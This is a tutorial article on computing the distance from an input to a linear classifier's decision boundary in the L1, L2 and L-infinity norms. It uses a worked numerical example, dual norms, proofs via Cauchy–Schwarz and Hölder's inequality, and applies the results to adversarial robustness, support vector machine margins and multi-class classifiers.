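# Distance to a linear decision boundary: measuring robustness in the L2, L1 and L-infinity norms

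## Linear classifiers, perturbations and the three norms

A linear classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into two classes by means of a weighted sum. The input x is a list of d numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the number of times each word of a vocabulary occurs in an email. The classifier has one weight for each entry, and these weights form a second list, w. It also has a constant, b. Multiplying each entry by its weight, adding up the products and then adding b gives the score:

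w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The classifier assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. In a linear spam filter, words typical of spam have positive weights, words typical of ordinary mail have negative weights, and a message with a positive score goes to the junk folder.

The smallest change that would give an input the other label is the distance from that input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, this distance can be calculated exactly because the boundary is flat. It became a security concern once people began to change inputs on purpose. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace research on such attacks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get an email past a linear spam filter and leave it readable. Interest grew sharply after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties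 of neural networks*, searched for the closest image that a neural network would label differently and found one that looked almost identical to the original. They called such inputs adversarial examples, and the distance to the nearest one has since been used to measure how hard a classifier is to fool.

### The score and the decision boundary

All the arithmetic uses one example, with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the input x = (2, 1). The score is 3·2 + 4·1 + 0 = 10, so x gets the positive label, which we assume is correct.

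The score of 10 depends on the scale of w and b, so it isn't a distance. If we multiply both by ten, the score of x rises to 100, but every input keeps its label and the distance from x to the decision boundary stays the same. To get a distance, we divide the score by the size of w, and how we measure that size depends on how we measure the change to x.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero. With two input numbers it is a line, with three it is a plane, and with d it is a hyperplane, a flat set of dimension d − 1 that divides the space in two. In the example it is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, which runs through the origin and the point (4, −3).

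The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. Any two points u and v on the boundary have score zero, so w·u + b = 0 and w·v + b = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(u − v) = 0. The vector u − v lies along the boundary, and a zero dot product means a right angle, so w is perpendicular to every direction within the boundary. In the example, (3, 4)·(4, −3) = 12 − 12 = 0. The vector w points towards the positive side, because a step along w always raises the score. Changing the constant b only shifts the boundary parallel to itself.

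### The smallest change that flips the label

A perturbation is a vector r that an adversary, or chance, adds to the input. Its effect on the score is easy to write down:

w·(x + r) + b = (w·x + b) + w·r

The new score is the old score plus w·r, so r affects the label only through w·r. In the example the score starts at 10, so w·r must be −10 to bring it to zero. The perturbation (−2, −1) does this by moving x to the origin, and (−6, 2) also works, since −18 + 8 = −10. The task is to find the smallest of the infinitely many perturbations that satisfy this condition.

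Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, minimise the size of the perturbation r subject to f(x)·f(x + r) ≤ 0, where f is the score. The product is negative when the two scores have opposite signs and zero when x + r is exactly on the boundary, so they count reaching the boundary as a flip. This convention is sensible because points on the far side can be arbitrarily close to the boundary, and without it there would be no smallest perturbation. In practice it makes little difference. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), whose search method often ends on the boundary itself, makes the final perturbation 2 percent longer to reach the other side.

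For an input that the classifier labels correctly, the size of this smallest perturbation is the robustness margin. If the label is already wrong, an adversary who wants an error needs no perturbation. Published averages treat these misclassified inputs differently. Szegedy and colleagues measure the change needed to produce a wrong label, while Fawzi and colleagues measure the change needed to alter whatever label the classifier gives, right or wrong. The second average is larger for the same classifier because misclassified inputs no longer count as zero.

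A classifier can be highly accurate even when its inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues show this with a toy task in which small square images contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. The images with a vertical line are also slightly brighter all over, by an amount a per pixel, and those with a horizontal line are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier that compares the total brightness of the pixels with a threshold makes no errors. Yet if a is 0.01 on a scale where the line has brightness 1, darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by 0.01 puts it on the boundary, even though the line is still plainly vertical. They also point out the opposite failure, in which a classifier gives every input the same label and is therefore immune to all perturbations but useless.

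### The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms

To say which perturbation is smallest, we need a way to measure size. A norm is a function that assigns a size to every vector. Only the zero vector has size zero, doubling a vector doubles its size, and the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. Most work on robustness uses one of three norms. The last column of the table gives the size of the example's perturbation, (−2, −1), in each norm.

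| Norm | Size of r | Size of (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the absolute entries, \|r₁\| + … + \|r_d\| | 3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √(r₁² + … + r_d²) | √5, about 2.24 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute entry | 2 |

The same change to the input therefore has three sizes, and the smallest label-changing perturbation in one norm is not necessarily the smallest in another. The perturbation (−2, −1) is not the smallest in any of the three norms.

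The budget ε is the largest perturbation size that the adversary may use, measured in a stated norm. The norm ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations within that budget. In two dimensions, the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes at distance ε from the centre. The L2 ball is a disc of radius ε. The L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, from −ε to ε in each coordinate. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. Their boundaries meet where they cross the axes and are farthest apart along the diagonals. With ε = 1, the perturbation (1, 0) is within budget in all three norms, (0.7, 0.7) is within budget in L2 and L-infinity but not in L1, and (1, 1) is within budget only in L-infinity.

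The differences between the norms grow with the number of coordinates. An image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, each with a brightness that can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. With a budget of 1 under the L1 norm, the adversary can turn one pixel from black to white or change all 784 by about 0.0013 each. Under the L2 norm, the same budget allows the adversary to change one pixel completely or all of them by 1/28, about 0.036. Under the L-infinity norm, a budget of 1 is no restriction, since every pixel can change completely at the same time, so useful budgets are much smaller.

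An L1 budget thus allows large changes only if they are few. An L2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, which is the total energy of the perturbation. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each coordinate but not the number of coordinates changed. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) observed the same pattern in attacks on VGG-19, a neural network for image recognition. The smallest perturbation that changed the label was concentrated on a few pixels for norms near L1 and covered the whole image for norms near L-infinity.

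Rotating the coordinate axes changes a vector's L1 and L-infinity sizes but not its L2 size. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), whose L2 size is still 1 but whose L1 size is about 1.41 and L-infinity size about 0.71. A limit on the L1 or L-infinity size of a perturbation is therefore only as meaningful as the coordinates themselves. For word counts, L1 is the total number of words that a spammer adds or removes. For pixels, L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel value. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trace the weakness of neural networks to their largely linear behaviour. They note that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that.

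### Budgets, worst cases and random noise

An input withstands every attack within the budget ε exactly when its robustness margin, in the same norm, is greater than ε. A value of ε is almost meaningless unless the norm is stated. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) therefore includes both the norm and the radius in the definition of an adversarial example, and treats the norm ball as a threat model, an explicit assumption about what the adversary can do. The norm ball is not a theory of which images look alike to people.

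The choice of any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, so Biggio and Roli recommend raising the strength of the attack step by step and plotting the accuracy that remains. They sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross. The one that is more accurate on untouched inputs loses accuracy faster under attack, so a designer who expects attacks may prefer the other. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017) applies this kind of test to programs that detect malware in PDF files, giving the simulated attacker more knowledge and more freedom to alter the file at each stage, and reports that such detectors are easy to evade. For most classifiers, the curve depends on how good the simulated attack is. For a linear classifier, it can be computed from the distances without simulating an attack, because the accuracy that remains at budget ε is the share of inputs that are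 classified correctly and lie farther than ε from the boundary.

All of this concerns the worst case, an adversary who knows w and picks the most damaging perturbation available. Random noise of the same size is much less dangerous. In the running example, keep the magnitudes 2 and 1 but choose the two signs by tossing a coin:

| Perturbation | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | −10 | 0 |
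| (−2, 1) | −2 | 8 |
| (2, −1) | +2 | 12 |
| (2, 1) | +10 | 20 |

All four perturbations have the same size in each of the three norms, but only the first brings x to the boundary. The average change in the score is zero because noise with mean zero has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including w, a fact that Goodfellow and colleagues use. An adversary chooses the sign of each entry of r so that every contribution moves the score toward the boundary, whereas the contributions from random noise largely cancel.

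Robustness to random noise therefore needs its own probabilistic definition. Fawzi and colleagues define it as the largest radius at which a random point on the sphere around x has a different label from x with at most some small, fixed probability. This radius is at least the L2 distance to the boundary, since no perturbation within that distance changes the label, and it can be much larger.

Szegedy and colleagues compared designed perturbations with random noise on MNIST digits. One of the models they tested was a linear classifier, which chooses among the ten digits by comparing ten scores. It misclassified 6.7 percent of its unperturbed training images. Perturbations designed against it, with a root-mean-square size of 0.062 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify all of them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, nearly five times as large, produced an error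 rate of only 15.6 percent. In a separate illustration, they used noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable to a person, and 51 percent of the images still got the right label.

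## Computing the Euclidean distance to the boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, an exact formula gives the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation in the L2 norm. The distance from an input x to the decision boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector:

D2 = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

In the running example the score is 10 and the length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 10/5 = 2. This formula has two short proofs. One uses right angles and shows where the closest boundary point lies. The other uses an inequality, and its method carries over to the L1 and L-infinity norms.

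### Dropping a perpendicular

Because w is perpendicular to the boundary, the straight way there from x runs along w. Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, derive the distance by taking a step of unknown length t in this direction. The vector w/‖w‖₂ has length 1 and points towards the positive side, so an input with a positive score has to move against it. The step ends on the boundary when the new score is zero:

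w·(x − t w/‖w‖₂) + b = 0

Since w·w = ‖w‖₂², the left side simplifies to w·x + b − t‖w‖₂. Solving for t gives t = (w·x + b)/‖w‖₂, and putting this value back gives the point p where the step ends:

p = x − (w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂²

If the score is negative, t is negative too and the step goes along w instead of against it. The step's length is |t| in both cases.

In the example, p = (2, 1) − (10/25)(3, 4) = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The score of p is 3·0.8 + 4·(−0.6) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so p is on the boundary. The perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) has length √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2.

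This establishes that the boundary has a point at distance 2, but not yet that it has none closer. For that we need Pythagoras. Let z be any other point on the boundary. The line from x to p runs along w, and the line from p to z lies within the boundary, so the two meet at a right angle. The line from x to z is the long side of a right triangle:

‖z − x‖₂² = ‖p − x‖₂² + ‖z − p‖₂²

The last term is positive unless z and p are the same point, so every other boundary point is farther from x than p is. The table shows this for three other points on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0. In each row the last column is 4 more than the middle one, because the squared distance from x to p is 4.

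| Boundary point z | Squared distance from p | Squared distance from x |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6), which is p | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| (4, −3) | 16 | 20 |
| (−4, 3) | 36 | 40 |

The point p is the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary. Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, describes the smallest L2 attack on a linear classifier as this projection, with w/‖w‖₂ as the best direction and the score divided by ‖w‖₂ as the step size. Making the example's step 2 percent longer brings the score to −0.2, just past the boundary.

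The formula assumes that every point is a possible input. If the entries of x could not be negative, the attacker could not use (0.8, −0.6). Raising its second entry to zero gives (0.8, 0), which has a score of 2.4 and keeps the original label. The only boundary point without a negative entry is the origin, at a distance of √5, or about 2.24, from x. Restrictions like this cannot reduce the distance, so D2 remains a lower bound.

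### The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

The same result follows without any geometry. A perturbation r takes x to the boundary when w·r = −(w·x + b). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large a dot product can be, given the lengths of the two vectors:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖r‖₂

For any r that reaches the boundary, the left side equals |w·x + b|. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ gives

‖r‖₂ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

So no perturbation shorter than D2 can reach the boundary. In the example, a perturbation of length 1.9 in any direction changes the score by at most 5·1.9 = 9.5, so the label stays the same.

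It remains to show that some perturbation is as short as the bound allows. In two dimensions an identity makes this easy to see:

(w₁² + w₂²)(r₁² + r₂²) − (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)² = (w₁r₂ − w₂r₁)²

The right side is a square, so it is never negative, which proves the inequality. It is zero exactly when r is a multiple of w, and the same condition for equality holds in any number of dimensions. The only multiple of w with the required dot product is r = −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖₂², which is the step from x to p. The perturbation (−2, −1), which moves x to the origin, is not a multiple of (3, 4). The identity gives 25·5 − 100 = 25 for this perturbation, which is positive, so its length, about 2.24, is above the minimum.

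*Support Vector Machines (SVM)* (Yu, 2024) uses this approach and states the result for a general norm, with the L2 norm as the typical case. The perpendicular proof does not generalise this way, because Pythagoras' theorem applies only to Euclidean lengths.

### The steepest direction, rotation and duality

The L2 distance agrees with everyday intuition partly because the perpendicular to the boundary is also the direction in which the score falls fastest per unit of length. A step of length 1 can lower the score by at most ‖w‖₂, and only a step directly opposite to w achieves this. The distance is therefore the score divided by ‖w‖₂. The table compares four directions from x = (2, 1), where the score is 10.

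| Direction of a step of length 1 | Fall in score | Length needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8), straight against w | 5 | 2 |
| (−0.71, −0.71), both coordinates equally | 4.95 | 2.02 |
| (0, −1), second coordinate only | 4 | 2.5 |
| (−1, 0), first coordinate only | 3 | 3.33 |

Which direction lowers the score fastest depends on how we measure the size of a step. Davenport and Romberg (2026) point out in *Algorithms for unconstrained minimization* that the negative gradient, which for a linear score is −w, is the steepest direction relative to the Euclidean norm. Chan calls this L2 direction the fastest, ahead of the diagonal direction that solves the L-infinity problem, but this is right only for Euclidean length. If we instead measure a step by its largest change to any one coordinate, the diagonal step (−1, −1) lowers the score by 7, while the step of the same size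 along −w, (−0.75, −1), lowers it by only 6.25.

An attacker with a fixed L2 budget also changes the score most by moving the example perpendicular to the boundary. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) perturbs two-feature training data this way, moving each example by ε along w/‖w‖₂ in the direction that works against its label. With a budget of 1, the score in the running example falls from 10 to 5.

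Rotating the coordinate axes leaves D2 unchanged, because rotation preserves dot products and Euclidean lengths. Suppose we rotate the axes so that the first points along w and the second along the boundary. Then w has coordinates (5, 0) and x has coordinates (2, −1). The score is still 5·2 + 0·(−1) = 10. The boundary is now the second axis, so the distance from x to it is the first coordinate of x, which is 2. Stretching one axis, for instance by switching from metres to centimetres, does change D2.

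In the formula for D2, ‖w‖₂ is the largest change in score that a perturbation of length 1 can cause. This maximum is an example of a dual norm. Lecture notes from the University of Washington define the dual norm of w as the largest value of w·v over all vectors v of size at most 1. For L2 perturbations in the example, the maximum is 5, at v = (0.6, 0.8), and 5 is also the Euclidean length of w. The L2 norm is its own dual, so the same norm measures both inputs and weights. Other norms can differ from their duals, and Zhao's general formula divides the score by the dual norm of the weights.

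### Why the raw score is not a distance

Unlike the score, D2 does not depend on the scale of w and b. Multiplying both by 10 raises the score to 100, but it also raises the length of w to 50, so D2 stays at 100/50 = 2.

A higher score therefore doesn't mean a classifier is more robust. A second classifier with w = (0, 20) and b = 0 gives x = (2, 1) a score of 20, twice the score in the running example, but the distance from x to its boundary is 20/20 = 1.

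One remedy is to divide w and b by ‖w‖₂ in advance, so that the weight vector has length 1 and the absolute score equals the distance. In the example, the weights become (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2.

Changing b alone, however, moves the boundary. A change of Δb shifts it by |Δb|/‖w‖₂. In the original example, raising b from 0 to 5 raises the score to 15 and the distance to 3.

### How large the distance can be

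Since rescaling has no effect, one might ask what does make the distance large. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, use the distance formula to derive a limit. In the notation used here, their argument rests on

D2 ≤ ‖x‖₂ + |b| / ‖w‖₂

Setting x = 0 in the formula for D2 shows that the last term is the distance from the origin to the boundary. The inequality therefore means that the shortest path from x to the boundary is no longer than a path that goes through the origin.

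Walker and colleagues require |b|/‖w‖₂ to be at most a constant λ, which limits D2 to ‖x‖₂ + λ. Without this cap, increasing |b| with w fixed could move the boundary arbitrarily far away, and the classifier would then give the same label to every input of ordinary size. For an input with a positive score, D2 reaches the limit only if w is a positive multiple of x and b/‖w‖₂ = λ.

In the running example b is 0, so the limit is the length of x, which is √5, or about 2.24. The actual distance is 2 because w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1) point in slightly different directions. With w = (2, 1), the score would be 5 and the length of w would be √5, so the distance would be √5, equal to the limit. But a linear classifier has only one weight vector, which cannot align with every training input when the inputs point in different directions. Walker and colleagues study neural networks, which can behave like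 a different linear classifier around each input. They prove that, under their constraints, such a network is most robust at its training inputs when its local weights at each one are a multiple of that input.

When b is 0, the ratio D2/‖x‖₂ is the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x, here about 0.89. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure a classifier's robustness by averaging this ratio over many inputs, to account for the length of each input when judging the length of its perturbation.

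### More than two classes

A linear classifier with several classes has a weight vector and a constant for each class, and it assigns each input to the class with the highest score. The boundary between the chosen class and another class is the set of inputs where their scores are equal. This boundary is also a hyperplane, and its weight vector is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore apply the two-class formula to every other class, dividing the gap in score by the length of this difference, and take the smallest result.

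The nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose three classes have the weight vectors (3, 4), (0, 2) and (0, 0), and all the constants are 0. The scores of x = (2, 1) are then 10, 2 and 0. For the class with score 2, the gap is 8 and the difference in weights is (3, 2), whose length is √13, so the distance is about 2.22. For the class with score 0, the gap is 10 and the difference is (3, 4), whose length is 5, so the distance is 2 and the shortest perturbation leads to this class.

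### Signed distance and misclassified inputs

Leaving out the absolute value gives the signed distance, (w·x + b)/‖w‖₂, whose sign shows which side of the boundary the input is on. The textbook section *Separating Hyperplanes* notes that the score, w·x + b, is proportional to the signed distance. For a single two-class classifier, sorting inputs by the absolute value of their scores therefore also sorts them by their distance from the boundary.

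The signed distance indicates only which label the classifier gives. To show whether that label is correct, we multiply the signed distance by the true label y, which is +1 or −1. The product is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. The table adds two inputs to the running example, and the classifier gets the last one wrong.

| Input | True label y | Score | Signed distance | y × signed distance |
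|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | −5 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

The value −1 means that the misclassified input would have to move one unit to reach the boundary of the correct region, but its robustness margin is 0. Yu gives two definitions, one that keeps the negative value and one that replaces it with zero.

The mean distance over the three inputs in the table is 0.67 if the misclassified input's distance is counted as negative, 1 if it is set to zero, and 1.33 if it is counted as positive. The last option treats a misclassified input one unit from the boundary the same as a correctly classified one at that distance.

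### The geometric margin of a support vector machine

Ng and Ma call the product in the last column of the table the geometric margin of the classifier with respect to each example. For a correctly classified input, it equals D2. The geometric margin with respect to a whole training set is the smallest of these values. The margin is 1 for the set of the first two inputs in the table, and adding the third lowers it to −1. Yu explains that a classifier that makes errors on the training set has a negative margin, with absolute value equal to the distance from the boundary to the farthest misclassified example.

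A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to have the largest possible geometric margin. Its definition usually fixes the scale of w and b so that the closest training inputs have a score of +1 or −1, which makes the margin 1/‖w‖₂. For the first two inputs in the table, dividing the original weights by 5 gives this scale. The input (1, −2) then has a score of −1, w has length 1, and the margin is 1.

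Published uses of "margin" vary. Yu warns that people often apply the term to the score multiplied by the label, without dividing by ‖w‖₂, which is harmless only while ‖w‖₂ stays constant. The width it refers to is also ambiguous. The strip around the boundary that contains no training inputs extends 1/‖w‖₂ to each side, for a total width of 2/‖w‖₂, but *Separating Hyperplanes* gives its thickness as 1/‖w‖₂. Only the one-sided width is a distance from an input to the boundary.

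If the geometric margin is greater than ε, no L2 perturbation of size up to ε changes the classification of any training input. Because the margin is a minimum, one outlier can determine it. Ng and Ma give an example in which a single outlier makes the best boundary swing sharply and leaves a much smaller margin. The guarantee covers only the training set. *Separating Hyperplanes* points out that new inputs can fall inside the empty strip. Measuring the classifier's robustness on a new input therefore requires computing D2 for that input.

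## Computing the distance in the L1 and L-infinity norms

The formula for D2 has a counterpart in every norm. The score stays the same, and only the number we divide it by changes:

D = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖′

Here ‖w‖′ is the dual norm of the weights. For L-infinity perturbations the dual norm is L1, so the distance in the running example is 10/(3 + 4) = 10/7, about 1.43. For L1 perturbations the dual norm is L-infinity, and the distance is 10/4 = 2.5.

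### The dual norm

The dual norm of w is, as before, the most that a perturbation v of size at most 1 can raise the score:

‖w‖′ = max { w·v : ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

In the L-infinity norm, v has size at most 1 when every entry lies between −1 and 1. The sum w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d is largest when each entry is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as its weight. Each term then equals |w_i|, so the sum is the L1 norm of w. In the example, v = (1, 1) gives the largest sum, 7.

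In the L1 norm, the absolute values of the entries of v add up to at most 1. Each entry counts in proportion to its weight, so it is best to put the whole total on the coordinate with the largest |w_i|. The maximum is therefore this largest |w_i|, the L-infinity norm of w. In the example, the best choice is v = (0, 1), which gives 4.

It is easy to divide by the wrong norm. Dividing by the L-infinity norm of the weights to find the L-infinity distance gives 10/4 = 2.5 in the example, which overstates the true distance by 75 percent.

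L1, L2 and L-infinity belong to the family of Lp norms. The Lp norm of v is (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p), and its dual is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, if p is 3, q is 1.5. In *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004) treat L1 and L-infinity as the limits of this rule. As p falls towards 1, q grows without bound, and vice versa.

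### Proof of the distance formula

The proof follows the same two steps as the Cauchy–Schwarz proof for L2. The first step finds a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that reaches the boundary, and the second finds a perturbation of exactly that size. The lower bound comes from Hölder's inequality:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is the case p = q = 2 of Hölder's inequality. A version for every norm, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖′ ‖r‖, follows from the definition of the dual norm. If r is not zero, then r/‖r‖ has norm 1, so its dot product with w is at most ‖w‖′. The same is true of −r, so the bound also holds for the absolute value. Carrizosa and Plastria (2004), in *Optimal expected-distance separating halfspace*, call this the generalized Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

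A perturbation r takes x to the boundary when w·r = −(w·x + b). Putting this into the inequality and dividing by ‖w‖′ gives

‖r‖ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖′

In the example, an L-infinity perturbation of size 1.4 changes the score by at most 7·1.4 = 9.8, so the label stays the same.

For the second step, take a vector v of size 1 for which w·v equals ‖w‖′, and rescale it:

r = −((w·x + b) / ‖w‖′) v

The dot product of this r with w is −(w·x + b), so x + r is on the boundary. The size of r is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖′, which equals the lower bound and completes the proof.

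The second step needs a vector v that attains the maximum, and one always exists when there are finitely many coordinates. *Phelps Type Duality Results in Best Approximation* (Cobzaş, 2002) proves the formula for all normed spaces, including infinite-dimensional ones, where such a vector may not exist. When it doesn't, the boundary has points whose distance from x is as close as we like to the value in the formula, but no closest point.

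### A ball that grows until it touches the boundary

We can also picture the distance by placing a norm ball of radius ε around x and letting ε grow from zero. Every point in the ball has the same label as x until the ball touches the boundary, and the radius at first contact is the distance. In the example, the lowest score in the ball is 10 − ε‖w‖′. The table lists this score at four radii.

| Radius ε | L1 ball (diamond) | L2 ball (disc) | L-infinity ball (square) |
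|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 10/7 | 4.29 | 2.86 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 |

The square touches the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0 first, at its lower left corner. The disc touches it next, at radius 2, where the line is tangent to the disc. The diamond touches it last, at its bottom corner. An exercise in *The (continuous) dual* (de Boor, 2002) gives a general version of this picture. When the radius equals the distance, the boundary meets the surface of the ball but not its interior.

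### The closest move in each norm

The point of first contact is the closest boundary point, and the vector from x to that point is the smallest perturbation. The diamond touches the boundary at its bottom corner, which differs from x in only one coordinate, while the square touches it at a corner that differs from x by the same amount in both.

| Norm | Divisor | Closest move | Distance in the example | Closest boundary point |
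|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest \|w_i\| | change only the coordinate with the largest \|w_i\| | 10/4 = 2.5 | (2, −1.5) |
| L2 | ‖w‖₂ | move along w | 10/5 = 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| L-infinity | ‖w‖₁ | shift every coordinate equally, up or down according to the sign of its weight | 10/7, about 1.43 | (0.571, −0.429) |

An input with a positive score moves toward the boundary when coordinates with positive weights decrease and those with negative weights increase. For a negative score, the directions are reversed. In the L-infinity norm only the largest change counts, so after one coordinate has moved, moving the others equally far adds nothing to the size. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks, also changes the coordinates by equal amounts. In the L1 norm every change adds to the size, so the smallest change uses only the coordinate that moves the score toward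 zero fastest.

For norms between L1 and L-infinity, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, give an explicit formula for the closest point on the boundary. Each coordinate moves by an amount proportional to |w_i| raised to the power q − 1. For L2 the power is 1, so the moves are proportional to the sizes of the weights. For L3 it is 0.5, which makes the moves more equal. The perturbation in the example is then about (−1.31, −1.52), and the distance is 1.79. As p grows, the power approaches 0 and the moves approach equal size. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the coordinate with the largest weight.

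With more than two classes, the distance is again the smallest over all the other classes. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) prove a lower bound for a broad range of classifiers and note that it is exact for linear ones. For a linear classifier, the distance for each other class is the gap in score divided by the dual norm of the difference in weights.

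The nearest class can depend on the norm. Suppose the running example's class, with score 10, has two rivals. Class A has weights (3, 0) and constant −5, so its score at x = (2, 1) is 1. Class B has zero weights and constant 0, so its score is 0. The gap to A is 9 and the difference in weights is (0, 4), which has size 4 in every norm, so A is at distance 2.25 in all three. The distances to B are the same as in the running example: 2.5 in L1, 2 in L2 and about 1.43 in L-infinity. A is therefore the nearest class in L1, while B is nearest in L2 and L-infinity.

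The formula also covers distances that depend on the direction of a change. No norm can express these, because r and −r always have the same norm. Carrizosa and Plastria measure distance with gauges, which don't require this symmetry. Suppose removing a word takes a spammer twice as much effort as adding one. If we count 2 for each unit removed and 1 for each unit added, the easiest way to bring the example's score from 10 to zero is to lower the second coordinate by 2.5, which takes an effort of 5. An input with a score of −10 needs that coordinate raised by 2.5 instead, which takes an effort of only 2.5. The two inputs are equally far from the boundary in every norm, but under this gauge the first is twice as far away as the second.

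### Ties and zero weights

Several boundary points can be at the minimum distance D from x. Cobzaş describes them all. In the notation used here, they are the points x + r where the perturbation r satisfies w·r = −(w·x + b) and has size D.

In L1, more than one point on the boundary can be closest to x when two or more coordinates tie for the largest absolute weight. With w = (4, 4) and b = 0, the score of x = (2, 1) is 12 and D1 is 12/4 = 3. An attacker can subtract 3 from the first coordinate, subtract 3 from the second, or split the 3 between them in any proportion. The closest points form the segment from (−1, 1) to (2, −2), because one side of the diamond lies along the boundary.

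In L-infinity, there is more than one closest point when a weight is zero. With w = (0, 4) and b = 0, the score of x is 4 and D∞ is 1. The second coordinate has to fall by 1, but the first has no effect on the score and can move by up to 1 either way. The closest points form the segment from (1, 0) to (3, 0), which is the bottom side of the square. de Boor's conditions for equality in Hölder's inequality give the same result, since they fix the L-infinity move only where the weight is not zero. By convention the sign of zero is zero, so a program that computes the move from the signs of the weights will leave coordinates with zero weight unchanged.

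Zero weights don't create ties for the closest point in L1, and equal weights don't create them in L-infinity. The closest point in L2 is always unique because a disc has no flat sides.

### Rotating the axes

When the first axis lies along w, as in the rotation that left D2 unchanged, the example becomes w = (5, 0) and x = (2, −1). The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of (5, 0) are all 5, so all three distances are now 2.

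| Axes | w | D1 | D2 | D∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.43 |
| First axis along w | (5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w halfway between the axes | (3.54, 3.54) | 2.83 | 2 | 1.41 |

The classifier and the input are the same in every row, and only the axes used to describe them change. D1 and D∞ change because the positions of the diamond's and square's corners depend on the axes. Over all rotations in this example, D1 ranges from 2 to 2.83 and D∞ from 1.41 to 2, and the last two rows show these extremes.

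Franceschi and colleagues use a weight vector with a single nonzero entry, like the one in the second row, to show how much the axes matter for random noise. Such a classifier depends on only one coordinate, so the problem becomes one-dimensional under L-infinity perturbations.

Converting an image's pixel values to frequency components with a length-preserving transform also leaves D2 the same but generally changes D1 and D∞. Changing the units of a coordinate affects all three distances and can change which coordinate the L1 attack alters. Suppose we measure the first coordinate of the original example in units twice as large. Its value becomes 1 and its weight becomes 6, which leaves the score at 10. The first coordinate now has the largest weight, so the L1 attack alters it instead of the second, and D1 falls to 10/6, about 1.67.

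### Limits on the inputs

When the inputs have limits, such as a pixel's minimum and maximum brightness, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance in every norm. The bound is exact if at least one of the closest points lies within the limits.

With limits, the exact distance no longer has a simple closed form. It is still easy to compute because, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes, the limits lead only to simple convex optimisation problems for linear classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko give a procedure for each of the three norms. All three start with how far each coordinate can move in the direction that brings the score towards zero before it hits a limit. If both coordinates in the running example must stay in [−1, 3], the first can fall by 3 and the second by 2.

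For L1, a greedy procedure sorts the coordinates by absolute weight, from largest to smallest, and moves the first one until either the score is zero or the coordinate reaches its limit. If the coordinate reaches its limit first, the procedure continues with the next one. In the example, the second coordinate falls by the full 2 that its limit allows, which lowers the score by 8. The first coordinate has weight 3, so it must fall by 2/3 to remove the remaining 2. D1 rises from 2.5 to 8/3, about 2.67, and the closest point is (1.33, −1).

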